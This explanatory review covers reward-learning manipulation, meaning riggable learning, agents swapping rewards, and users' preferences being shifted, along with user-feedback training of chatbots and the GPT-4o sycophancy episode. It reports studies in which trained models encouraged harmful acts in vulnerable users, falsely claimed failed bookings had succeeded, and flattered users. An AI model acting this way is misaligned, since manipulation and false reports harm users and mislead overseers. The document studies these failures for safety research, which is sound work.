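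One example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker reward function R_B is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor reward function R_D gives 1.

A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the system expects to end up with doesn't depend on its policy. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R be the average reward function after history h. Then

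Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · e(h)

must be the same for every π, both at the start and after any partial history.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function is a fact about the environment μ, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the system is in. Formally, some distribution P(R | η, μ) has to exist such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

Which of these properties the child's process has depends on what the child believes about the parents:

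| The child's belief | Expected result of asking either parent | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents would give the same answer, and either answer is equally likely | half R_B, half R_D | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | half R_B, half R_D | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | R_B from the mother, R_D from the father | riggable |

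If the parents' answers are independent, the child cannot be learning a fact about the environment. In an environment where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, asking the mother would make the child certain of R_B, and asking the father would make the child certain of R_D. Both would therefore have to be correct in the same environment.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever the system plans to look at, the average of its possible later beliefs about the environment equals its present belief. So if the right reward function depends only on the environment, the average reward function the system expects is the same under every policy.

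The converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. Every unriggable process then has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same observation probabilities and the same average reward function after every history, so the best policy is also the same. The full set of deterministic environments is always large enough, though some of them may be impossible. The resulting reward functions can look strange. For the child with independent parents, one solution assigns 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D when both parents would say banker, and an equal mix of R_B and R_D when they would disagree. If the mother says banker, these two cases are equally likely and their reward functions average to exactly R_B, but nobody would describe either mixture as the child's real goal.

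The 2021 follow-up essay *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that unriggability by itself is also fragile. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and now expects her to say "banker", which leads to R_B, with probability 0.8. The probability is only 0.5 if the child asks the father, so the child can now steer the result by choosing whom to ask. If the parents had agreed on an answer in advance, the diary would have changed both probabilities equally.

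### Actions that are worse under every candidate reward

In a variant of the earlier example, the child is still certain that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, but asking the mother subtracts 1 point under both reward functions.

| Action | Reward under R_B | Reward under R_D | Reward function adopted | Reward the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
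| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks the mother, because the formula for V compares 9 points on one scale with 1 point on another instead of comparing both actions on the same scale.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward under every candidate reward function. Under a riggable process, the best policy may or may not accept such a loss with the actual reward functions, but there is always a way to relabel them, keeping the structure of the process, so that it does.

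The words "with certainty" matter because a sensible policy can look worse on average under every candidate. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier essay on the same theory, gives the example of an agent that finds out which of two rewards is correct and then maximises it. Say this earns 1 point on the correct reward and loses 2 on the other. If each is equally likely to be correct, the policy averages −0.5 on both, which is worse than doing nothing, but it always earns 1 point on the correct reward.

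Unriggable processes still allow some manipulation. In another of the 2020 paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

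A learning process can be riggable even when it includes careful checking. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language account of the paper, describes an AI system that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by questioning two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. If it asks a random guard immediately and accepts the answer, the process is unriggable, though it may learn the wrong thing. If it accepts an answer only after making sure which guard is honest, it can avoid an inconvenient answer by never becoming sure. Similarly, an assistant that accepted the reader's verdict only once it was certain she had checked the sources could avoid an inconvenient verdict by never becoming certain.

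### Learning what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The developer picks a default policy π_d and defines the target as what the process would have learned under it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π_d, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

A learner that can influence the preference it is learning is like a system told to maximise whatever reward is written on a paper in a sealed envelope an hour from now. The system can write its own reward. If its target is instead what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on, it gains nothing by changing the message.

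The researchers tested the repair in a small grid. The father stands one square from the agent's starting point and the mother two squares away in the other direction. Money (worth 10 under R_B) and a stethoscope (worth 1 under R_D) lie on either side of the start, and each step costs 0.1. Until the standard agent asks a parent, it gives each reward function a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent's target is the answer the mother would give, which the researchers also treat as correct when they compute the true reward.

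| Parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate of its reward | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say banker, the standard agent still goes to ask her, because it can adopt R_B only after hearing her answer. When both parents are sure to say doctor, it avoids them and takes the money, since half of R_B is worth more to it than all of R_D. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, and it gets the wrong goal whenever they disagree. The scoring favours the counterfactual agent by design, so these results illustrate the failures but don't measure how common they are.

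The repair is hard to apply outside a grid. For the reader of reports, the default might be a year of short and thorough reports in equal numbers, and the target would be her preference at the end of that year. Unless the assistant actually followed the default, it would have to predict that preference without observing it, and a wrong model of how her tastes develop would produce a wrong target. The method also discards good influence. If a report teaches her a lesson that gives her a reason to change her mind, her new preference counts only if she would also have learned that lesson under the default.

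Armstrong and colleagues add that developers would need to define terms such as "asking" precisely enough for a system to apply them. They also expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Repeatedly retraining a model on new feedback seems to be such a process, which makes their ideal hard to combine with current practice.

### Two objections

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* thinks the paper's mathematical approach is probably a dead end. Suppose a system's reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles, and nothing the system does can change that function. The learning process is then uninfluenceable, but the system still has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The commenter wants further constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

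As the example shows, the name "uninfluenceable learning" suggests more protection than the property guarantees. An assistant whose permanent target is the reader's approval has nothing left to learn, so it can't rig its learning, but it still gains by making her easier to please. The property protects her only if the target itself doesn't reward changing her.

The same commenter warns that if people's answers can be influenced, a prior that assumes they can't be is false, and the system may act badly because of it.

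Another commenter, on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, proposes a simpler remedy, in which the system chooses each action by its current estimate of the reward and updates the estimate only afterwards. The commenter imagines an agent for which asking permission always scores 2 points more than acting without it. If the agent gives someone heroin without asking, it sees their pleasure and adopts scores of 5 for giving it without asking and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and the scores become −1 and 1. An agent that takes these updates into account when planning compares 5 with 1 and gives the heroin, while an agent that scores both actions with the same estimate asks first.

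The essayist replies that the current estimate also depends on what the agent has already done. This is true, but the proposal still removes the agent's reason to plan a change in its target. It doesn't prevent accidental changes. An assistant might send short reports because they take little work to produce, and the reader might get used to them. The assistant's next estimate would then include a preference it had caused unintentionally.

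### Language models trained on user feedback

Recommender systems were an early concern because their developers keep retraining them on users' behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites simulation studies by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) as evidence that maximising user feedback gives recommenders an incentive to influence people in harmful ways. The paper then looks for the same incentive in chatbots.

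The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, collected new ones from the updated model, and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

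| Setting | What the trained model did | What it exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | encouraged violence, theft or drug use | a wish the user already had |
| Political questions | agreed with the user, however extreme the view | an opinion the user already held |
| Help with bookings | claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or discouraged users from booking | the user's inability to see the error |
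| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | left out the bad consequences, so more users went ahead | a decision the user had not yet made |

In the first two settings, the model catered to preferences that stayed the same. Discouraging a booking and encouraging someone to try something harmful for the first time come closer to changing what a person wants. But the user in each case was a language model following instructions, so the results show that training can produce such strategies, but not how well they work on people.

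In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. This matters for real products because a chatbot often has information about its user. When paid evaluators judge its answers instead, it usually has no information about them as individuals, so it can exploit only weaknesses that they share.

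The obvious safeguards did poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect. When a trained model had private space to reason, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

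Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. Each conversation had only one or two turns, so the harm didn't depend on long-term planning. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't make the harm noticeably worse. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback they used is not representative of real users in every setting, but argue that a small minority of gameable users would be enough for the behaviour to emerge.

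### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

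The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Such a mistake reaches many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so 2% of them would have been 10 million people.

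None of this shows that anyone's preferences changed. People who already enjoy agreement will rate an agreeable model highly, and the full release lasted only a few days. OpenAI could have tested for a change by asking users, before and after the update, to choose between answers that the updated model had not written. Users who had only been flattered should make the same choices both times. OpenAI's account includes no such measurement, and simulated users could not provide one, so both cases are much better evidence of flattery than of changed preferences.

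### How to check that drift comes from outside

A designer who wants to follow drifting preferences should first find out whether the preferences would have drifted without the system. The most direct test is to randomly assign some users to a fixed policy, such as an equal mix of short and thorough reports, and the rest to the learning system. After six months, both groups compare the same reports. If the share who prefer thorough reports falls from 80% to 60% in both groups, the learning system probably didn't cause the drift. If it falls to 60% in the learning-system group but only to 75% in the fixed-policy group, the learning system accounts for about 15 of the 20 points. The fixed-policy group is essential because people's answers vary even when no system is trying to influence them, as in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study.

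A comparison of averages can still miss serious harm to a few people. If a system shifts 2% of users by 50 points and leaves the others alone, the average moves by 1 point. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2 points. Detecting the 1-point shift four times out of five would take nearly 40,000 people per group. Designers should therefore also compare groups who might be easier to influence. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious outputs from the conversations used in training, because general tests may never trigger the behaviour.

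A system's effects on the reward it learns can also cancel out on average. The chess agent's swap, for example, changes its reward function in every game but leaves the average unchanged. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guesses that a process is unriggable when the system's decisions have no average effect on the learned reward, and uninfluenceable when they have no effect in any individual case. A designer can measure average effects by experiment, but ruling out individual effects requires assumptions about how the system could affect a person, because nobody can observe the same person under two different policies.

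The designer can also test the system's own predictions. Suppose an assistant assigns a 70% probability to the reader preferring thorough reports. If it predicts that this probability will be 60% in a month whichever reports it sends, it is predicting outside drift. If it predicts 60% after a month of thorough reports but 30% after a month of short ones, its predictions imply that its learning process is riggable. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the process is unriggable, because the assistant's model of the reader may be wrong.

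Finally, the designer should check whether the training reward includes ratings that people will give after the system has had time to change them. If it does, the system can raise its reward by changing those people. Scoring each output with a fixed reward model prevents this, but the booking experiment shows that a model can still exploit feedback within a single conversation. In that case, the designer can compare users' ratings with records the users don't see, such as whether the booking went through.

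If these checks suggest that the system is causing the drift, giving more weight to recent judgements will reinforce it. The designer then has to decide whether to serve the preference people had before or the one they have now. Researchers formalise this choice with dynamic-reward MDPs, models in which a system can change a person's reward function.

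## Whose judgement counts when earlier and later preferences disagree

Suppose the assistant's developers know exactly what the reader values today, what she would value after a year of short reports, and how each report would change her preferences. They still have to decide which preferences to use when judging that year of reports.

The same problem can arise without any influence from a machine. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. The assistant has to override either her current request or her earlier one. It already knows both preferences, so learning more about them wouldn't settle which one it should follow.

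### A model in which the person can change

The standard model of sequential decisions, called a Markov decision process (MDP), has a single reward function. The *dynamic-reward MDP* of Carroll and colleagues adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes everything about a person that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change both the world and the person:

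T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′ when the world starts in s and the person in θ.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ over the whole period, including the times when the person is no longer in θ. Sometimes a single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach, so it doesn't matter which θ is used to evaluate policies. If no such policy exists, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*.

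In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state Bob scores each showing at −100, and as a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 in both states, a system that always shows him conspiracies gets these totals:

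| Number of steps | Scored by his view at each step | Scored by his initial view | Scored by his final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

If each step is scored by Bob's view at that step, the first showing loses 100 points, the second recovers them, and each later one adds to the total. The best policy at any horizon above 2 is therefore to convert him. Scoring by his final view favours converting him even at a horizon of 1, because he approves by the end of that step.

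Bob's initial view protects him only because he started in his natural state. A system that first meets him as a conspiracy theorist would keep showing him conspiracies. If he lost interest by chance and objected, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Collecting new judgements from Bob wouldn't necessarily end it, since a system that has kept him in one state will get the same answers again.

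Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also lead an assistant to change those preferences, which the method is meant to avoid. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. His assistant maximises the score under his initial preferences by encouraging him to become a poet and remain one, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet. The assistant's objective doesn't reward changing his tastes, but they change as a side effect of pursuing what he first asked for.

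Most people would say that Bob's natural view should count because his other view comes from manipulation, but the model doesn't represent that reason. Suppose the action were a piano lesson, which a child hates at first and enjoys once she can play. The numbers could be identical, yet many people would side with the later view. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, and conclude that the formal structure alone may not be enough to identify the right answer.

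### Planning less far ahead

Developers could try to avoid the question by limiting how far ahead a system plans. The reader of reports valued thorough reports at 6 and short ones at 2, but would value short ones at 9 after receiving 50 in a row. If each report is scored by her preferences when she receives it, sending only short reports becomes better than sending only thorough ones once the assistant plans at least 117 reports ahead.

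Carroll and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in a broad class of cases. They consider finite problems with two reward functions, in which each action has only one possible result and the person can't change back. If her long-run average score after the change exceeds the best average available without it, scoring each step by her view at the time favours the change at every sufficiently long horizon. Here 9 is more than 6, so the threshold must exist.

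A short horizon prevents influence that takes many steps or brings a delayed reward, but it favours influence that brings an immediate one. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's score immediately and damages her trust afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while a longer horizon lets it account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The right horizon therefore depends on which kinds of influence are possible in a given product, and some products may allow both.

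### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement to use when scoring each action. Three of the rules refer to *inaction*, meaning what would happen if the system did nothing.

| Objective | What scores the actions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's view at each moment | it rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | her view at the end | it ignores every earlier objection, so it permits almost any influence |
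| Initial reward | her view at the start | it locks that view in, and may still change her and leave her unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | the views she would have had under inaction | it gives up on helping her improve on those views, and may still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | her view at each moment, but only for policies under which her views develop as they would under inaction | it often permits little except inaction |
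| Myopic reward | her present view of the next step only | it allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | one view that the designers consider correct | they have to justify their choice, and pursuing it may change her away from it |
| ParetoUD | every view she could reach | it often permits only inaction |

Existing methods resemble several of these. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery has already influenced them. Fitting a reward model once and then training a chatbot to maximise it over long conversations comes closer to initial reward. If a therapy user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when developers collect his judgements, the chatbot will encourage those patterns even if he would later have questioned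 them.

ParetoUD is one of the two objectives that Carroll and colleagues devised. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could reach. From these policies, ParetoUD selects one that cannot be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. It can allow beneficial influence, as in teaching or therapy, if every version of the person would accept the result. In Bob's case, only inaction is unambiguously desirable.

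When inaction is a poor alternative, ParetoUD has the opposite problem and permits too much. If the assistant does nothing, the reader gets no reports, which scores 0. Suppose that a thorough report would still be worth 1 to her after she lost patience with long ones. Over 200 reports, sending only thorough ones scores 1,200 by her original preference and 200 by the later one. Sending only short ones scores 400 and 1,800. Both plans score higher than inaction by both preferences, and neither plan can be improved by one preference without becoming worse by the other. ParetoUD therefore accepts either plan, including the one that changes her preference.

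The examples are very small, and Carroll and colleagues chose them to expose failures. The examples show that none of the eight rules is safe everywhere, but not how often any would fail in a real product. They also assume that the system knows every reward function and how its actions change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, because the conflict remains even with complete knowledge. If designers insist on benefits that no version of the person would dispute, the system may do almost nothing. The alternative is to judge for themselves which influence is acceptable, which they may get wrong.

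Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgement counts. They suggest extending the model so that the reward function, which can already score an action, can also directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. The model could then capture much of the difference between a piano pupil, who wants her tastes to change, and Bob, who doesn't.

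### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Another approach is to give every view some weight. In 2019 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed this for a person who has to make a decision when she expects her values to change. He treats her past, present and future selves like members of a group, gives each a weight, and recommends the option they value most on weighted average.

Take a woman who is deciding whether to save 15% or 10% of her income for retirement. Her selves assign these utilities:

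| | Future self | Present self | Past self | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6.67 | 6.00 |

Saving 10% is best under equal weights, and saving 15% is best under the second set. If the present and past selves have equal weights, the answer changes when the future self's weight passes about 37%.

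Pettigrew offers considerations for setting the weights but no formula. A past self deserves more weight the more she sacrificed for her goals. If someone has practised the French horn for years in order to become a musician, it would seem wrong for him to switch to physics on a whim. A future self deserves more weight the more of her beliefs, hopes and values she shares with the present one, which usually favours the near future over the distant future. This consideration therefore doesn't support the 50% weight in the savings example, where the future self may be decades away. One could defend that weight on the separate ground that she will live on the money.

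Unlike the eight objectives, weighting a later self by the beliefs it shares with the earlier one treats large and small changes differently. Converting Bob alters many of his beliefs, so his converted self would get a low weight, and if that weight is below 50%, the average favours leaving him alone. The piano pupil keeps nearly all her beliefs and gains a new pleasure, so her later self would get a high weight. But the same rule gives little weight to the later view of someone who has left a cult, which most people would trust more than the earlier one.

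Slow influence could also get past it. Suppose a system shifts a person's outlook by 5% a month. After two years, she keeps only about 29% of her original outlook (0.95²⁴). But a system that always plans just one month ahead would never consider a future self who differed from her current self by more than 5%.

The average also depends on how the utilities are scaled. Doubling all of the future self's utilities does not change her preferences, because utilities have no natural unit, but with equal weights, saving 15% would then win by 9.67 to 8. Multiplying her utilities by 1.2 would be enough to reverse the original result. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* raises this objection for a single agent that is unsure which of two utility functions is its own. Adding a constant to one of the functions does not change what their weighted sum recommends, but rescaling it usually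 does.

Real-time reward has the same weakness, since it adds the −100 from Bob before his conversion to the +100 from Bob after it. If the converted Bob's approval were worth only 10 on a common scale, showing him conspiracies would increase total reward only at horizons above 11.

A more technical objection is that Pettigrew's way of averaging can give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. He averages the selves' beliefs and their utilities separately, then combines the results. He doesn't average their final rankings, because Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

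Suppose one self is sure she will retire to a city, and values that at 10 and the countryside at 0. Another is sure she will retire to the countryside, and values that at 10 and a city at 0. If "retirement" is a single outcome, both selves value it at 10, so the average is 10. If city and country are separate outcomes, averaging gives each a probability of one half and a utility of 5, so retirement is worth only 5. Pettigrew responds by using a description so fine that adding detail would make no difference. It isn't clear that such a description always exists.

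*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether a person should be treated as a group of earlier and later selves. It cites philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard, who argue that a life has a practical unity that a collection of separate moments lacks. On this view, someone who keeps a promise to herself isn't overruling another self. This objection is most persuasive for commitments like Alice's, whose purpose was to bind her later choices, and less persuasive when a person's tastes drift.

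### Experiences that cannot be judged beforehand

Averaging requires a number for the future self's preferences, and L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, has argued that a person sometimes can't supply one. On her account, people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. Someone who has never been a parent doesn't know what it would be like for her, so she can't work out its value by imagining it. The experience may also change what she cares about, in which case she would have to choose a future self whose evaluation she can't anticipate.

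Not every new experience is like this. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024), by Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues including Paul, compares seeing red for the first time with drinking an avocado and raspberry milkshake. A person who knows how the ingredients taste can imagine the milkshake, but a colour-blind person can't work out what red looks like from what she already knows.

They propose a test for this difference using simulated agents. An agent first learns to act in one environment, then gains a new kind of observation and has to adapt. The researchers compare its learning time with that of a similar agent whose earlier knowledge they have scrambled. If the intact knowledge saves no time, they classify the new experience as epistemically transformative. In their demonstration, an agent from a two-dimensional world moves either to a three-dimensional world, which is their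 example of a transformative change, or to a larger two-dimensional one, where it can build on what it has learned.

In this test, "knowledge" means a policy for reaching goals, and the researchers choose the rewards. The test can therefore measure how useful old skills are in a new situation, but not how much someone will value being in it. Ongchoco and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree, which suggests predictions about future selves may also range from reliable to worthless.

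Pettigrew thinks an estimate of the future self's utility is enough. An AI system might get one by asking people who have already had the experience. How accurate the estimate must be depends on the choice. In the savings example with equal weights, the recommendation changes if the future self's utility for saving 15% is above 11 instead of 10, so even a small error matters. With the other weights, it changes only if that utility is below 7.5. Other people's reports give an average for people like her, and that average is weaker evidence when they disagree widely about the same experience.

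### Settling a comparison by convention

Even if no fact determines how one self's utilities compare with another's, people may still be able to agree on a comparison. *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others* (Narens and Skyrms, 2018) studies how two people could reach such an agreement.

Suppose Anna and Ben both want the only ticket to a concert. Anna considers how much she stands to gain or lose, and estimates the same for Ben on her own scale u. Her *tradeoff constant* is the ratio of the two:

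a = (u(best for Anna) − u(worst for Anna)) / (u(best for Ben) − u(worst for Ben))

Anna's ratio a doesn't depend on her unit of utility, because the unit cancels. Ben forms a ratio b of the same two differences on his own scale. If Anna thinks the ticket matters twice as much to her as to Ben, a = 2. If Ben thinks it matters twice as much to him as to Anna, b = 0.5.

When Anna and Ben disagree, they take turns moving part of the way towards the other's ratio. Narens and Skyrms prove that for a large class of such rules the two ratios converge. Anna and Ben can then express both stakes on a common scale and give the ticket to whoever has more at stake. The scale is a convention they created rather than a fact that existed beforehand, though they may later come to think of it as an objective truth.

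Who gives way first can decide the outcome. Suppose each moves halfway in proportional terms, so that Anna's first step takes her from 2 to 1. If she moves first, they settle on a ratio of about 0.79, and Ben gets the ticket. If Ben moves first, they settle on about 1.26, and Anna gets it. This may be acceptable for friends who will face many such choices and can take turns, but it is a less attractive way to decide who a person should become.

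In 2022, Kumar, Demski, Lopez-Wild and Herrmann proposed investigating an approach that treats one person as a group. The reader who has learned to love thorough reports and the reader who has lost patience with them would be two members of this group, and a convention would determine how to weigh their preferences against each other.

The two readers can't negotiate, however, because at most one of them will exist, and the assistant's reports help determine which one. Somebody would have to bargain for them, and if the assistant did, it would also decide who gives way first. The developers would also have to choose which possible future readers to include. If they gave each one an equal vote, an outcome would get more votes when they divided it into more versions.

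Methods that do without a true preference need another way to avoid bad results. They should tend to improve the judgements they start from and remain open to correction. Pettigrew's average changes as the person's values change, but it doesn't favour better values over worse ones. If someone expects to become authoritarian, her future authoritarian values still count in the average. Conventions can also change, but an agreement between two robbers on how to divide the proceeds still counts as a convention. Recursive quantilizers, a proposal in which question-answering systems repeatedly select their own successors, are meant to allow both improvement and correction. But people have to supply the initial standard of good behaviour, and the proposal is still too abstract to show whether it would work in practice. All three methods require a judgement about which changes are improvements.

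### Agreed norms as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and others, concludes that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone cares about and has no authority of its own. When someone's preferences change because they have learned something, a system can try to serve the better-informed ones. When preferences change through drift, choice or a new way of life, neither the earlier nor the later ones are better informed, and comparing them can't settle which to serve.

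The paper proposes aligning each system with norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants and leave hard choices to her. It would let her values develop without manipulating her, and it would refuse to harm other people on her behalf. It would still learn each user's preferences, but the norms would determine how it used them.

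On this view, developers already use preference data in roughly this way. Evaluators in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than say what they personally want. The paper proposes making these standards explicit and having the people affected by a system negotiate them, because people would probably agree more easily on rules for a system than on a ranking of all outcomes or on how to weigh everyone's preferences.

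The assumption it attacks, that matching people's preferences means matching their values, is widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* builds on that critique in a review of 94 research papers, and finds that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. In a brief, the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI, 2026) observes that most AI systems deployed at scale still make this assumption.

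Norms don't automatically resolve the conflict between earlier and later preferences. In Alice's case, the norm of respecting her autonomy favours ordering the fast food. The paper also says that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, which favours refusing. An assistant could remind her of her earlier instruction and then do as she asks. Many people would accept that compromise, but someone still has to choose it. Similarly, applying a norm against manipulation requires someone to decide which influence counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues found that they couldn't avoid the same judgement when they tried to choose a reward function.

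AI systems may also change the norms that govern them. If millions of people use assistants that flatter them, they may come to see flattery as part of good assistance. Carroll and colleagues note that a dynamic-reward MDP can describe a group whose shared preferences change, so the question of whose judgement counts can also arise for a whole society.

A system whose reward depends on its current instructions, and which adds up its rewards over time, gains by persuading its user to give easier instructions. As a safeguard against this form of influence, the paper considers letting the system compare outcomes only when the user has given the same instructions at the same times in each. The system would then have no reliable preference for one series of instructions over another.

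A system that can plan ahead might still find a way around this. Suppose a task goes well 90% of the time, and the user switches to something else half the time, however it is going. Then 45% of tasks end well, 5% end badly, and she switches away from the other 50%. The system could instead make her switch away from every task that is going badly and 44.4% of those going well. She would still switch half the time, but every task she stayed with would end well. A system that counts this as an improvement has a reason to influence her in individual cases. The chess agent in the unriggable learning process exploited a similar gap, since its manipulation also left the average unchanged.

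Who controls the system matters as well. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lang defends his design for AI advisers that respect a person's aspirations and her identity over time. Queloz objects that more powerful parties could use such advisers to manipulate their users. Lang replies that a system that followed his design would rule out interference by third parties. His reply depends on companies following the design even when they could profit from shaping their users' preferences.

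Finally, people may fail to agree on any norms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that disagreement matters little when a system affects only its own user, because each person's system can follow different norms. When a system affects many people, its developers could use the norms that those people would agree to if they negotiated. Developers then don't need a vote on every question, but they rely on a prediction of what people would agree to instead of an actual agreement.

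## Preferences defined as the limit of a process of reflection

A developer who predicts what people would agree to is predicting a judgement that nobody has made yet. A single person's preference can also be a judgement that has not been made yet, as when the reader of reports asks for the length she would eventually settle on.

Let U_t(a) be the value she gives to option a at step t, where a step could be a month of experience or a round of argument. Her *limit preference* is

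U*(a) = lim U_t(a) as t → ∞

This means that for any margin, however small, her judgement eventually comes within that margin of U*(a) and stays there. If her judgement never settles, U* doesn't exist.

### Convergence and its speed

Knowing that the limit exists doesn't help the assistant choose a report today. Suppose the reader has valued thorough reports 1 point above short ones in each of the first 100 months. She might continue that way forever, or she might reverse in month 101 and value short reports 1 point higher from then on. Both sequences converge and fit everything the assistant has seen, but the limit favors thorough reports in the first case and short ones in the second. The same problem arises however many months the assistant has observed.

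Small changes aren't a reliable sign that her values have nearly settled either. Suppose the gap between her two values in month t is sin(ln t). The gap changes by less than 1/t each month, so after 1,000 months it moves by less than 0.001 a month. But it keeps swinging between +1 and −1 forever, with a peak in month t followed by a trough in about month 23t. An assistant that waited until her opinion stopped changing noticeably would stop at an arbitrary point in the swing.

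A known speed of convergence changes this. Suppose every estimate is within 1/√t of its limit:

|U_t(a) − U*(a)| ≤ 1/√t

At step 100, each value can still move by at most 0.1. An option that leads another by more than 0.2 will therefore still be ahead in the limit, even if its value falls by 0.1 and the other's rises by 0.1. A lead of g is final once the step number t exceeds 4/g², so confirming a lead of 0.1 takes just over 400 steps, and confirming a lead of 0.02 takes over 10,000. The assistant can never confirm an exact tie, but tied options are equally good, so it can choose either.

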